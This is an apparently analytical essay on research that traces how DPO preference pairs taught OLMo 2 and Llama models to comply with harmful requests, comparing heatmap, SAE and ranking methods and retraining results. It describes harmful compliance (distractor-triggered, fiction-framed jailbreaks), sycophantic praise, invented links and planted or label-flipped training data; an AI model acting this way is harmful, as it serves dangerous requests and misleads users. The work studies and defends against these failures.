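One group concerned bold formatting. When a user asked whether academic dishonesty can ruin a life, the SFT model answered in plain numbered steps and the DPO model added bold headings. A closely matching training pair had a prompt on an unrelated subject, asking for more detail about hunger and fullness in a "minimalist tone", and its chosen response was full of bold headings.

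A second group concerned longer greetings. The SFT model answered "hello" by asking how it could help, and the DPO model added an invitation to ask about any specific topic. In a matching training pair, the user asks in capital letters whether the model speaks Spanish. Both responses say yes, but the chosen one also offers practice.

The other two groups concerned harmful requests that the SFT model refused and the DPO model answered. The preferred response complies in one group, as with the insult to Toby, which matches the change, and refuses in the other, which opposes it. The pairs that favor refusal didn't prevent the change, at least on prompts like one asking for a role-play with two women who are attracted to the user's character. The DPO model wrote that scene, although the training data contained a strongly opposed pair in which a refusal was preferred to a sexual role-play about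 domination.

### Checks on the groups

Xiao and Aranguri checked whether the groups described real changes. They generated one response from each checkpoint to each of 500 random user prompts and counted the bold markers. The average rose from about 1.1 per response before DPO to 6.1 after it, though longer responses could account for part of the rise. For greetings, they sampled five responses to each of 16 short prompts, such as "Good morning". The average length rose from 20 tokens before DPO to about 34 after it.

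The researchers also drew eight new samples of 500 test prompts and 500 training pairs and found the same four groups, so the groups are unlikely to be accidents of one sample. But they reviewed the new heatmaps by hand, knowing what they had found in the first one. Asking someone else to describe the blocks without seeing the earlier labels would be a stronger test. The researchers acknowledge that each group may contain more than the feature they named.

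The method also produced readable groups in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. One was the role-play group, where the model gave harmful responses more often after DPO. In another, the model seemed to have learned to state criteria, such as a 200-word limit, while reasoning and to apply them throughout.

These checks confirm that the model's behaviour changed, but they don't show that the matching pairs caused the change. Xiao and Aranguri tested the cause only for the harmful behaviour, by retraining the model, so the bold text and longer greetings could come partly from other pairs. Similarity is often a poor guide to cause. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that for most behaviours tested, removing examples picked by activation-based and other methods did no better than removing random ones.

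### Whether behaviours correspond to directions

Cosine similarity is useful here only if a behaviour corresponds to roughly the same direction each time it occurs. This assumption is a version of the linear representation hypothesis, which Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) describe informally in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* as the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in some space. In their experiments with Llama 2, the hypothesis held for some concepts.

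*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compares the activations of chosen and rejected responses from preference data in nine settings. The difference was statistically significant in eight of them, with Llama 3.2 on the UltraFeedback dataset as the exception. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the visible separation disappeared. These results show that chosen and rejected responses differ on average, but the discovery method also needs the difference within a single pair to indicate which behaviour that pair rewards.

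Such comparisons are also linked in theory to the effect of training. Influence functions estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for more or less. *Concept Influence* (2026) adapts them to measure the effect on a concept instead of on a single output. It shows that simple probe-based methods, which compare activations with a direction for the concept, are first-order approximations of this measure. In its tests, the probe-based methods performed about as well and ran over ten times faster. A first-order approximation is accurate for small changes, but a full DPO run on several hundred thousand pairs may change the model too much for it to hold.

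Refusal itself only partly fits the assumption. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 categories of prompts that models decline or push back on, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities, questions with missing information and safe prompts that the model wrongly refused. Each direction was the average activation on that category's prompts minus the average on benign prompts. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between the 11 directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Hierarchical clustering separated refusals based on safety or policy from responses to unclear or impossible requests.

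Yet adding any of the 11 directions to the model's activations had almost the same effect. The model refused more prompts, both harmful and benign, and the directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. The effects of removing a direction varied more. Without the safety direction, the model refused far fewer harmful requests but still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the unclear or impossible ones.

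If compliance works similarly, two training pairs could both weaken refusal even though their vectors have a low cosine. The heatmap might split one problem into several groups or leave part of it out. Joad and colleagues' numbers don't transfer directly, because they measured activations just before the response, while Xiao and Aranguri average over the whole response. But Joad and colleagues' results still suggest that a low cosine is weak evidence that a pair is harmless.

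The cosine also depends on how one measures angles between activations. Park and colleagues derive a different inner product, the operation used to calculate lengths and angles, that they argue respects the structure of language better than the ordinary one. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that rotating all activations or scaling them equally doesn't change their cosines, but stretching some coordinates more than others can. In the worked example, (3, 4) and (4, −3) are perpendicular. If the first coordinate were ten times as large, they would become (30, 4) and (40, −3), with a cosine of 0.98. A few unusually large coordinates could therefore make unrelated pairs look alike.

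Some features don't correspond to a single direction. Yao and colleagues cite the days of the week, which models can represent as a circle in two dimensions. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) describes how a feature can form a curved surface, and argues that cosine similarity may still reflect distances along it. A behaviour that comes in degrees, such as how explicit a story is, might have this form. Mild and extreme examples could then fall into different groups, although neighbouring examples would still match.

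These problems are more serious when they hide a real group than when they create a false one. If the heatmap groups unrelated pairs, a developer who checks the model's responses will probably notice the mistake, but nothing prompts a developer to look for a group that never appeared.

### What the heatmap can miss

A sample of 500 pairs is 0.13% of the OLMo 2 preference data. A group of 10,000 pairs would supply about 13 of the 500 columns, enough to form a visible block. A group of 1,000 would supply 1.3 columns on average, and none in about 27% of samples. Eight samples would include about 11 of its pairs, but spread across eight heatmaps. A group this small could still affect the model, since a few hundred SFT prompts were enough to train Tulu 3 to identify its developer.

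The test prompts have the same limitation. If only one user prompt in a thousand triggers a behaviour, about 61% of samples of 500 prompts would contain no example of it, and most of the rest would contain only one. More test prompts and training pairs would help. But clustering all 378,341 columns would involve about 72 billion pairings, and no one could inspect the result by eye. A developer worried about refusals could instead sample only pairs in which one response refuses and the other complies. This would give up part of the method's main advantage, which is that developers don't have to guess what went wrong.

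The heatmaps from the fresh samples also show only points that passed a cosine threshold of 0.4. A filter like this is probably necessary. When a model's responses before and after DPO differ only by chance, the behaviour-change vector is short and mostly noise, but cosine ignores length and gives it the same weight as any other vector. The filter makes the groups look cleaner and more dominant than they are in the full data, so one can't estimate a group's share of the dataset from the size of its block. It also removes pairs that match a behaviour weakly. If DPO makes a model generally more compliant through many small effects, the discarded pairs could be much of the cause.

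The matrix doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Bold headings and compliance with dangerous requests both appear as blocks of colour, so a person has to read the examples and decide which group is worrying. Xiao and Aranguri don't claim that clustering alone would have led them back to distractor-triggered compliance, and their harmful group also included requests without a distractor. They suggest that automated interpretation could help. One simple version would use a judge model to score both responses to every test prompt for harm, then rank the groups by average increase. That would put harmful compliance at the top, but only for the kinds of harm that the judge recognises.

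Finally, the method works only after DPO has finished, because the behaviour-change vectors require responses from the trained model. Fixing the problem by changing the data therefore requires a second training run. Bhalla and colleagues instead inspect the preference data before DPO and try to predict what a model will learn from it.

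## Predicting overcompliance from a preference dataset before training

Bhalla and colleagues predict what DPO will teach a model using only the preference dataset, the SFT checkpoint and an SAE trained on that checkpoint's activations. They predict that DPO will amplify concepts that appear more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones, and suppress concepts that appear less often.

The prediction starts from the formula behind DPO, in which the best model multiplies each response's old probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Bhalla and colleagues treat the reward $r$ as a sum of contributions from separate concepts. If $q_i(x,y)$ measures how strongly the response $y$ to prompt $x$ expresses concept $i$, then

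$$\log \pi^*(y\mid x) = \log \pi_0(y\mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log q_i(x,y) + K(x)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $\pi^*$ is the best model for this reward, and $K(x)$ depends only on the prompt. If one of the concepts is answering rather than refusing, answers gain probability at the expense of refusals.

The formula assumes that the concepts are independent, but in real data they often aren't. For example, refusals are usually short and rarely contain bold headings, so labels that favour long, formatted answers can make refusals less likely even if nobody meant to penalise them.

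The method has two versions. The feature-conditioned version starts with a concept in the responses, such as refusal, and finds the parts of the dataset where it is more or less common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. The prompt-conditioned version starts with a kind of prompt, such as a request for illicit fiction, and finds how the chosen responses to it differ from the rejected ones.

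### Grouping SAE features

Bhalla and colleagues applied both versions to Dolci, using a Llama-3.1-8B model they had fine-tuned on Dolci's SFT data. Their SAE has about 65,000 features. A feature fires on a token if its activation there is above zero.

The paper describes this SAE's training inconsistently. According to the main text, the team trained it on layer 24 activations, using LMSYS chats and FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The appendix lists layer 20 instead of layer 24, and the Pile, another large text collection, instead of FineWeb. The appendix also reports that the SAE accounts for 83% of the variance in activations on Dolci's preference data, so the method can't detect anything in the remaining 17%.

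The first step is to group features that fire on the same texts. For each pair of features $g$ and $h$, the team calculated the normalised mutual information, which measures how much one feature's firing reveals about the other's:

$$\mathrm{NMI}(g,h)=\frac{H_g+H_h-H_{gh}}{\sqrt{H_g H_h}}$$

Here $H_g$ and $H_h$ are the entropies of the two features, which measure how hard it is to predict whether each one fires anywhere in a text, and $H_{gh}$ is their joint entropy. Entropy is the sum of $-p\log p$ over the possible outcomes, where $p$ is how often each outcome occurs. If two features each fire on 10% of texts, the score is 1 when they always fire together, 0 when they are independent, and about 0.03 when they never fire together, which is too small to matter much.

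The team then linked the 1% of feature pairs with the highest scores. They divided this network into groups with the Leiden algorithm, which finds sets of points that have many links to each other and few to the rest. They discarded groups with fewer than four features, which left 814. One of these covers scripture, doctrine and worship in Judaism and Christianity. The method does not use features outside these groups, even ones that fire on refusals.

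### Clustering pairs without their labels

The next step is to cluster the preference pairs by the concepts in their responses. Let $c_{i,g}$ be the share of tokens in the chosen response of pair $i$ on which feature $g$ fires, and $r_{i,g}$ the same share for the rejected response. For each feature group $T_m$, the pair gets an activity score:

$$s_{i,m}=\sum_{g\in T_m}\left(c_{i,g}+r_{i,g}\right)$$

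Swapping the chosen and rejected responses leaves this score unchanged. If the features in a refusal group have a total share of 0.8 in a refusal and 0 in an answer, the pair's score for that group is 0.8 whether the refusal is chosen or rejected. The insult to Toby, where the answer is chosen, could therefore end up in the same cluster as a similar insult where the refusal is chosen.

The clustering has to ignore the labels because the next step tests whether they lean one way within a cluster. In a dataset labelled by coin flips, clustering pairs by the difference between chosen and rejected responses would put pairs with a rejected refusal in one cluster and pairs with a chosen refusal in another. Each cluster would show a strong lean, but only because of how the pairs were sorted. Clusters based on $s$ would keep both kinds of pair together, so the lean would average out to about zero.

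Xiao and Aranguri's datapoint vectors depend on the labels, since swapping the two responses reverses the vector. Their analysis isn't circular, because they compare the vectors with changes in the trained model instead of testing whether the labels favor one kind of response.

Each pair now has 814 activity scores. Bhalla and colleagues set aside the 5% of pairs with the least activity, because their mix of concepts is unreliable. They scaled each remaining pair's list of scores to unit length, so that only the mix of concepts matters, and applied spherical k-means, a version of k-means that assigns each pair to the centre with the highest cosine similarity. The 246,849 remaining pairs formed 512 clusters, with a median size of 401 and a range from 28 to 2,025.

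A language model names each cluster from 50 of its prompts, 30 close to the centre and 20 chosen at random. It is given only the last 600 characters of each prompt, so it can miss a fictional setting at the start of a long jailbreak. The names don't affect the calculations, but a developer browsing hundreds of clusters will rely on them to decide which to open.

### Testing which side the labels favour

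To measure which side a feature group is on, the team counts a feature as present in a response if it fires on more than 1% of the tokens. Each feature adds 1 if it is present only in the chosen response, subtracts 1 if it is present only in the rejected one, and adds nothing otherwise. The average over the group is the pair's signed disparity:

$$u_{i,m}=\frac{1}{|T_m|}\sum_{g\in T_m}\left(\mathbf{1}\{c_{i,g}>0.01\}-\mathbf{1}\{r_{i,g}>0.01\}\right)$$

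where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

The threshold prevents a stray firing in a long response from counting, but it may also miss one harmful sentence in a long, otherwise harmless story. A feature counts as present in a ten-token refusal if it fires once, but in a 400-token answer it has to fire on at least five tokens.

In an invented example, a cluster has four pairs, and a group of refusal features are all present in every refusal and absent from every answer. The refusal is rejected in three pairs, so $u$ is −1 for each, and chosen in the fourth, so $u$ is +1. The average is (−1 − 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = −0.5. If the average for the rest of the dataset is +0.1, the difference is −0.5 − 0.1 = −0.6, which means the labels favor refusal less in this cluster than in the rest of the dataset.

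In general, the difference for data cluster $k$ and feature group $m$, and the Welch statistic that compares it with chance variation, are

$$\Delta_{k,m}=\bar u_{\mathrm{in}}-\bar u_{\mathrm{out}},\qquad z_{k,m}=\frac{\Delta_{k,m}}{\sqrt{v_{\mathrm{in}}/n_{\mathrm{in}}+v_{\mathrm{out}}/n_{\mathrm{out}}}}$$

where $\bar u$ is the average disparity, $v$ its variance and $n$ the number of pairs, inside and outside the cluster. With four pairs, $z$ is only about −1.2, which could easily be chance. A cluster of 400 pairs with the same proportions would give about −14.

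The 512 clusters and 814 feature groups give about 417,000 combinations to test, so thousands would look significant by chance. The team therefore splits the dataset into odd and even rows, calculates $\Delta$ in each half and keeps only combinations with the same sign in both. This filter is weak alone, because noise would pass it half the time. Most of the protection against chance results comes from ranking the combinations by the smaller of the two halves' effects in absolute value. If the halves give −0.7 and −0.5, the combination ranks by 0.5.

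Small clusters are still more likely to rank high by chance, because their averages vary more. The average for a cluster of 28 pairs varies by chance nearly four times as much as the average for a cluster of 401. The default minimum size of 25 doesn't help, because every cluster in this run is larger. Near-duplicate prompts are also likely to fall in both halves, so comparing the halves can't show that a result comes from one repeated template.

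Goodfire has put the results for Dolci in an online viewer, with one map of the data clusters and another of the feature groups. Clicking on a point shows the examples behind it. In the viewer's notes, Goodfire warns against reading $z$ as a literal measure of significance, because the pairs aren't independent. The viewer's default ranking differs from the one in the paper's appendix. It starts with $\Delta$ and subtracts the cluster's average across all feature groups and the feature group's average across all clusters, leaving what is specific to the combination. For example, if $\Delta$ is −0.6, the cluster's average is −0.1 and the refusal group's average is −0.2, the combination ranks by −0.3.

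### A lean that covers the whole dataset

Comparing each cluster with the rest of the data removes differences that aren't specific to any cluster. For instance, if chosen responses tend to be longer, many features will appear in them more often, and the subtraction corrects for this.

The same subtraction can hide a general push towards compliance. If refusal features had an average disparity of −0.4 in every cluster, $\Delta$ would be 0 everywhere, though DPO would probably make the model refuse much less. A general tendency to comply fits the results from OLMo 2 and the other models better than a set of separate habits does, so a developer should check the refusal group's average disparity over the whole dataset before looking at any cluster. The viewer partly provides this information with a badge on each feature group, which shows whether the group tends to fire in chosen responses,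 rejected ones, both or neither.

An average over all pairs can also understate a problem. In most clusters, neither response refuses in most pairs, and these pairs have a refusal disparity of about 0. Suppose a cluster has 2,000 pairs. If the chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses in 200 of them, and the rest contain no refusals, the average is only −0.1. The compliance share is 100%, because it counts only pairs with one refusal and one compliant response. As with the heatmap, running the method on only the pairs with one refusal and one compliant response would give a clearer signal.

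### Starting from the prompt

The feature-conditioned version groups pairs by their responses, so a cluster can mix safe and harmful prompts. Bhalla and colleagues designed the prompt-conditioned version to separate safe prompts from harmful ones.

For each pair, they record how strongly every SAE feature is active in the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, using either its highest activation or the share of tokens on which it fires. They then use k-means, rather than the Leiden algorithm, to form prompt groups, whose features tend to be active on the same prompts, and response groups, whose features have chosen-minus-rejected differences that rise and fall together across pairs. Both kinds are separate from the 814 groups described above.

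Each prompt gets a score for how strongly it expresses each prompt group, and the team selects the highest-scoring pairs for that group. For every response group $R_m$, it then calculates how far the chosen response in pair $i$ moves towards those features:

$$w_{i,m}=\frac{1}{|R_m|}\sum_{g\in R_m}\frac{D_{i,g}-\mu_g}{\sigma_g}$$

where $D_{i,g}$ is feature $g$'s activity in the chosen response minus that in the rejected one, and $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g$ are the mean and standard deviation of this difference over the dataset. The final step compares the average of $w$ for the selected pairs with the average for all others. The labels help to form the response groups here, but only the prompts determine which pairs the team selects, so the comparison isn't circular.

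Suppose a dataset has 1,000 preference pairs, each with a refusal and a compliant response to a harmful request. The request is stated plainly in 900 pairs and framed as fiction in the other 100. The refusal is chosen in 70% of the plain pairs and 10% of the fictional ones. If a chosen refusal counts as +1 and a rejected one as −1, the average is +0.4 for the plain pairs, −0.8 for the fictional ones and +0.28 overall. Judging by the overall average, the data seems to teach refusal, but the average for the fictional pairs suggests that fictional framing would likely jailbreak a model trained on it.

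Dolci contains real examples like this. One prompt group the team highlights contains requests for taboo and illicit fiction, and the viewer lists the response features that the labels favour or oppose for those requests. The same approach could in principle find OLMo 2's distractors, if some SAE features respond to word limits in prompts. But the method examines one prompt group at a time, and most requests with a word limit are harmless. The harmful ones would be a small part of the selected pairs unless the developer looked for prompts that belong to both a word-limit group and a harmful-request group.

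### How well the predictions matched the trained model

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained a model on Dolci with DPO and had the SFT and DPO models respond to prompts from the same dataset. They ran the responses through the SAE and compared the change in each feature group with the change predicted from the labels. $R^2$ was 0.9 for the feature-conditioned version and 0.58 for the prompt-conditioned version, where each prediction is about a response group on one kind of prompt.

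$R^2$ is the share of the variation in the observed changes that the predictions account for. If it comes from a straight-line fit, which seems likely, the values correspond to correlations of about 0.95 and 0.76. The first is high for a method that uses no information from the trained model. It suggests that a simple comparison of chosen and rejected responses captures most of how DPO changes the broad content and style of responses.

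The $R^2$ of 0.9 is weaker evidence about overcompliance because it summarises hundreds of feature groups, most of which have nothing to do with refusal. The broadest concepts in the feature-conditioned version include formatting, refusal phrases and the typical tone of an assistant. Large changes in formatting could produce a high $R^2$ even if the prediction for refusal were poor. The figure also seems to measure predictions based on how strongly the whole dataset favours or disfavours each feature group, not on how a cluster differs from the rest of the data. If so, it doesn't show that the method can identify which of the 512 clusters will change the model's behaviour.

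A straight-line fit also needs the DPO results to determine the line's slope, so before training, a developer would know which concepts should change more than others, but not by how much. The SAE measures both the predicted and the observed changes, so a missing feature for some kind of harmful content affects both and doesn't lower the $R^2$. The prompts also came from the training dataset, and real users' requests may differ from them. The published values cover only one model and one dataset.

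For refusal itself, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change. The feature-conditioned version flagged refusal as a concept that DPO would change and found preference pairs that favour compliance with unsafe requests, and the model gave more harmful responses after DPO. The method didn't predict a rate of harmful responses to compare with the measured rate.

The team used predictions from the prompt-conditioned version to design more specific tests. They wrote 100 prompts for each of four suspected behaviours and compared the Llama model's responses before and after DPO. One of the behaviours was the fan fiction about the pond, and the table shows the other three.

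| Behaviour | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Names the benchmark that an anonymised description refers to | 8% | 25% |
| Invented web links in answers on sensitive topics | 37 | 412 |
| Praise for the user after nonsensical physics questions (scale of 1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 |

All four behaviours increased on new prompts, so the predictions held beyond the training examples. The physics result also shows why the prompt-conditioned version is useful. Goodfire had expected DPO to make the model more sycophantic in general, but standard sycophancy tests showed little change. The increase appeared only with a kind of question that those tests don't include.

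The four behaviours don't give a success rate, because Bhalla and colleagues present them as "some of the most interesting and egregious results" rather than a random sample of the predictions. To estimate how often a warning is right, researchers would have to test perhaps 50 randomly chosen predictions, including some that rank low, and count how many come true.

Goodfire also describes a test in which the team rewrote about 5% of the training data so that responses mentioned goblins. The resulting model mentioned them in about half of its responses to one set of prompts. Goodfire says that its method identified the problem. But according to the paper, the team started with the known behaviour and built a direction for it from separate examples. This mainly tests whether a behaviour can be suppressed once it is known. A better test of discovery would have one group hide a behaviour in the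 data and another look for it without knowing what it was.

### Why rare clusters are hard to predict

Bhalla and colleagues attribute the lower $R^2$ of the prompt-conditioned version partly to the small size of its clusters, each of which is often about 0.1% of the data. In Dolci, that is about 260 pairs, which is enough to measure what the labels favour. If $w$ has a standard deviation of 1, its average over those pairs has a standard error of about 0.06.

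Prediction is difficult because the other 99.9% of the pairs also affect how the model responds to those prompts. At a batch size of 128, which the team used in the goblin experiment, a pair from such a cluster would appear in about one batch in eight, while every batch contains many pairs that favour fuller answers, more formatting or a friendlier tone. If those pairs make the model more willing to answer in general, it may comply more with some harmful requests even though the few pairs on that subject favour refusal. A small cluster that favours compliance may also have no visible effect if the model has already learned to comply from its SFT data.

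The outcome is also harder to measure, because a random sample of 1,000 Dolci prompts would include about one from a cluster of this size, so the observed change would be mostly noise. Sampling many responses to prompts from the cluster would fix this and show how much of the gap between 0.58 and 0.9 comes from measurement noise.

Before any testing, the prompt-conditioned version of the method also drops SAE features that appear in fewer than 200 pairs. A subject that occurs in 150 prompts can therefore influence the results only through broader features it shares with other prompts.

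The feature-conditioned version can have the same problems, since its median cluster of 401 pairs is only 0.15% of the data, close to the size that causes them in the prompt-conditioned version. Its $R^2$ is probably higher because it predicts changes in concepts that occur throughout the dataset, so a developer shouldn't have 90% confidence in a warning about a single cluster. A developer also shouldn't be that confident that a cluster with no warning is harmless, since even small groups of examples can affect a model.

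### Comparison with text embeddings and language models

Goodfire claims its method has two advantages over simpler ways of examining a dataset. SAE features separate the different aspects of an example, while a text embedding combines them in one vector. Goodfire also says its method can directly measure what will be learned from the data, which a language model reading the data "has to guess". The company has a commercial interest in these claims because it is building the method into Silico, its platform for developing models, and the same post invites readers to sign up for early access.

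Other work supports the first argument. Kostolansky's embeddings grouped examples by topic. Murray and colleagues had trouble with embeddings of whole prompts, but they solved the problem without an SAE, by embedding one attribute at a time. Separating the aspects of an example therefore seems to help, with or without an SAE.

The second argument is overstated. The SAE shows which concepts the model represents when it processes a response, which an outside reader can't see. But researchers still have to infer what the model will learn from the labels, and an $R^2$ of 0.58 for specific kinds of prompt leaves much of the variation unexplained. The method also relies on language models to describe its clusters, so it involves some of the same guesswork. A language model that reads the data could make the same kind of prediction by counting refusals among the preferred and rejected responses.

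SAE features can leave out information about preferences, too. *SparseRM* (2025) reports that a reward model performed poorly when given the raw activations of selected SAE features, because few of them are nonzero for any given response. Bhalla and colleagues reduce this problem by combining many features and tokens, but they don't test whether the resulting groups predict better or worse than ordinary activations.

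Their retraining experiments on refusal don't settle the question either. The team chose which pairs to remove using a single refusal direction, calculated from harmful and benign prompts, instead of the SAE clusters. This suggests that a developer who already suspects overcompliance may not need an SAE. The SAE is more useful for finding behaviours that nobody thought to check for.

Goodfire supports its claim of superiority with arguments and case studies, not a direct comparison. Ai2's September 2026 post about the work describes Goodfire's experiments and quotes two of its researchers but adds no tests. Ai2 also has a reason to welcome the results, since they show the value of its open data.

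A fair comparison would use SAE features, text embeddings and a language model separately to predict overcompliance from the same dataset before DPO, then test each set of predictions on new prompts after training. OLMo 2 would suit this well, because Xiao and Aranguri have already linked its distractor-triggered compliance to a particular set of preference pairs. If the SAE method flagged harmful requests with word limits from the preference data alone, and the simpler methods didn't, that would be good evidence for Goodfire's claim.

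## Ranking, removing and relabelling the responsible pairs

Xiao and Aranguri looked for the preference pairs that taught OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model distractor-triggered compliance. They scored all 378,341 pairs by how strongly each seemed to encourage the behaviour. They then removed or relabelled the highest-ranked pairs and retrained the model, using changes to random pairs as a control.

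Retraining can only test pairs in bulk. The best run that removed 30,000 pairs lowered the rate by 4.8 percentage points, or about 0.00016 points per pair. No test could detect an effect that small, so the score of a single pair remains an estimate, and such estimates can be poor. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) scored training examples by working backwards through a whole training run. In a model with 86 million parameters, these scores predicted the results of retraining little better than chance. They predicted well only over stretches of about 100 training steps.

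### Five ways to rank the pairs

The probing vector is the average of 150 behaviour-change vectors at layer 20, one for each prompt selected to show distractor-triggered compliance. A pair's score is the cosine similarity between its datapoint vector and this average.

To choose the layer, Xiao and Aranguri added the vector to the SFT model's activations at each layer from 16 to 26 and found that layers 19 and 20 worked best. Adding twice the vector at layer 20 raised harmful responses from 0% to 29%, compared with 7.63% after DPO. This shows that the direction can cause the behaviour, but retraining is needed to test whether pairs pointing in this direction taught it.

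The scores roughly follow a bell curve centred near zero. If the curve is close to normal, a maximum of 0.59 among 378,341 pairs implies a standard deviation of about 0.13. The 3,000th pair would score about 0.31 and the 30,000th about 0.18. The top 30,000 therefore include many pairs that only weakly resemble the behaviour.

Averaging can hide pairs that closely match one kind of prompt. As an alternative, the researchers compared each pair with each of the 150 vectors and kept the highest cosine as its score. Suppose two behaviour-change vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their average points along (1, 1). A pair with the vector (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.71 with the average but 1 with its closest match. For a pair with the vector (1, 1), the two scores are reversed.

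LESS, like Bi-Anchoring, ranks examples by comparing gradients. It was originally a method for selecting instruction-tuning data. To adapt it to DPO, Xiao and Aranguri turned the 150 prompts into preference pairs with the harmful response as the chosen one. A training pair scores highly if its DPO gradient resembles the gradients of those pairs.

Full gradients for a 7-billion-parameter model would be too large to store for every pair, so the researchers trained a LoRA on a random 5% of the data and used only the gradients of its parameters. They compressed these gradients to 8,192 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves dot products. They also rescaled the gradients to match the Adam optimiser's steps and averaged the scores over several checkpoints.

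The LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, rates both responses in a pair for toxicity from 0 to 100, without needing activations or gradients. The pair's score is the chosen response's rating minus the rejected one's, so a pair with an insult chosen over a refusal scores high. A variant also gives credit for following instructions, since the distractors are instructions. The judge can rank a dataset before DPO, when the resulting behaviour is still unknown, while the other rankings here start from prompts on which the trained model has failed. But like any content classifier, it misses pairs with harmless content that weaken refusal.

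### What the rankings cost

Ranking the whole dataset with the probing vector takes 12 hours on an H100 and costs about $30. LESS takes 128 hours and costs about $320, and the judge costs $500 in fees. Xiao and Aranguri say the probe works at a tenth of the cost of the alternatives "once trained", which is an important condition.

To find the 150 prompts, they sampled 100 responses to each of the 8,000 candidates, with and without a distractor, from both checkpoints. GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million responses. The judge ranking cost $500 for about 757,000 ratings. At the same price per rating, scoring the responses for the probe would have cost about $2,100, excluding the cost of generating them. The actual figure may differ because the responses and judge prompts were different.

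LESS used the same 150 prompts, so it is still more expensive than the probe. For a developer starting from nothing, the judge is probably the cheapest of the three. The probe's advantage grows if the developer can find suitable prompts with far fewer samples, or wants to scan several datasets for the same behaviour.

### Results after retraining

The table shows the harmful response rate after each change to the data. Without any change, it was 7.63%.

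| Ranking | 3,000 filtered | 12,000 filtered | 30,000 filtered | 3,000 switched | 12,000 switched | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 7.68% | 5.16% | 4.96% |
| Probing vector | 5.13% | 3.30% | **2.86%** | **6.38%** | 6.33% | **1.66%** |
| Maximum over 150 vectors | 4.98% | 5.86% | 4.52% | 6.52% | 6.34% | 1.77% |
| LESS | 3.75% | **3.10%** | 5.78% | 6.71% | **2.57%** | 2.51% |
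| Toxicity judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 6.89% | 4.63% | 3.73% |
| Toxicity and instructions judge | **3.17%** | 3.52% | 4.25% | 7.42% | 6.27% | 2.53% |

The probing vector gave the lowest rates at 30,000 pairs, reducing them by 63% with filtering and 78% with switching. With only 3,000 pairs filtered, both judge rankings and LESS did better. With 12,000 pairs switched, LESS was clearly best, and the probing vector did worse than random switching.

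Some of these differences are probably noise. Removing random pairs should change little, but the rates for the three random filtering runs and the unmodified baseline range from 6.67% to 8.18%. Each figure comes from one training run, and the confidence intervals account only for the choice of test prompts. The noise is probably smaller at lower rates, but the gap between the probing vector and the toxicity judge at 30,000 filtered pairs, 2.86% against 3.61%, is still too small to show which is better. The evidence that the rankings find pairs that matter is much stronger, because all of them beat random filtering at every size.

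Xiao and Aranguri suggest that LESS gets worse as more pairs are removed because gradients measure only local effects and become noisy for pairs unlike the test examples, but this doesn't fully explain the table. If LESS ranked the pairs between positions 12,000 and 30,000 almost at random, removing them should leave the rate near 3.10%, but it rose to 5.78%. Either those pairs included many that discourage the behaviour, or one of the runs was unusual. LESS didn't get worse when more pairs were switched instead of removed.

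The judge's results hardly change with the number of pairs removed, which suggests that its 3,000 top-ranked pairs include most of the responsible pairs it can identify. Many lower-ranked pairs may have equal ratings for both responses, which would make their order arbitrary. Removing the judge's top 3,000 pairs lowered the rate by 4.2 points, while removing the probing vector's top 30,000 lowered it by 4.8. The judge has a small built-in advantage because the same model, GPT-5-mini, scored the retrained models' responses.

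Adding instruction-following to the judge's criteria improved the ranking in three of the table's six comparisons and worsened it in the other three. The researchers conclude that the addition makes the ranking worse, but these results don't support a conclusion either way.

Rankings usually look better on planted data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 clean ones, and its gradient-based method found the harmful ones with nearly 100% precision. Those examples were plainly harmful, and the researchers knew which they were. In OLMo 2, no one knows which pairs are responsible, and ranking them means comparing mild insults with explicit fiction.

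Activation rankings are also limited in principle because, as *Concept Influence* points out, they measure how well examples align with a vector before fine-tuning and ignore the effect of removing those examples. *STRIDE* (2026) addresses this by fitting shifts in activations to the measured effects of training on subsets of the data, then estimating each example's contribution. It was tested on pretraining, so how well it would rank preference pairs is unknown.

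### How much of the switching effect is specific

In theory, switching a pair should do more than removing it. Let $h$ be the difference between the pair's two log-ratios in the DPO loss. Training on the pair raises $h$ with a force of $\beta\sigma(-\beta h)$, and removing the pair takes this force away. Switching also adds a force of $\beta\sigma(\beta h)$ in the opposite direction. The total change is therefore

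$$\beta\left[\sigma(-\beta h)+\sigma(\beta h)\right]=\beta$$

because the two values of $\sigma$ always add up to 1. At the start, when $h = 0$, removal changes the force by $\beta/2$ and switching by twice as much. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) builds defences on a similar result, that flipping a pair shifts its gradient by a vector independent of the model's parameters.

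Contrary to this expectation, every ranking worked worse with switching than with filtering at 3,000 pairs. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that a minimum number of correctly labelled pairs is needed to overcome the noise. But switching also removes the harmful labels, so it is unclear why it should do worse than filtering. Repeating these runs with different random seeds would show whether the difference is due to chance.

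Surprisingly, reversing 30,000 random pairs also cut the rate, from 7.63% to 4.96%, although most of those pairs have nothing to do with refusal. That is 45% of the 5.97-point reduction achieved with the probing vector.

The most likely explanation is that random switching weakens everything DPO teaches. Reversing about 8% of labels cancels the effect of another 8% of similar pairs, which leaves roughly 84% of the original training effect. The side effects are consistent with this explanation. The table compares the main runs on GSM8K (mathematics problems), IFEval (instruction following) and XSTest's safe prompts.

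| Model | Harmful responses | GSM8K accuracy | IFEval score | XSTest refusals |
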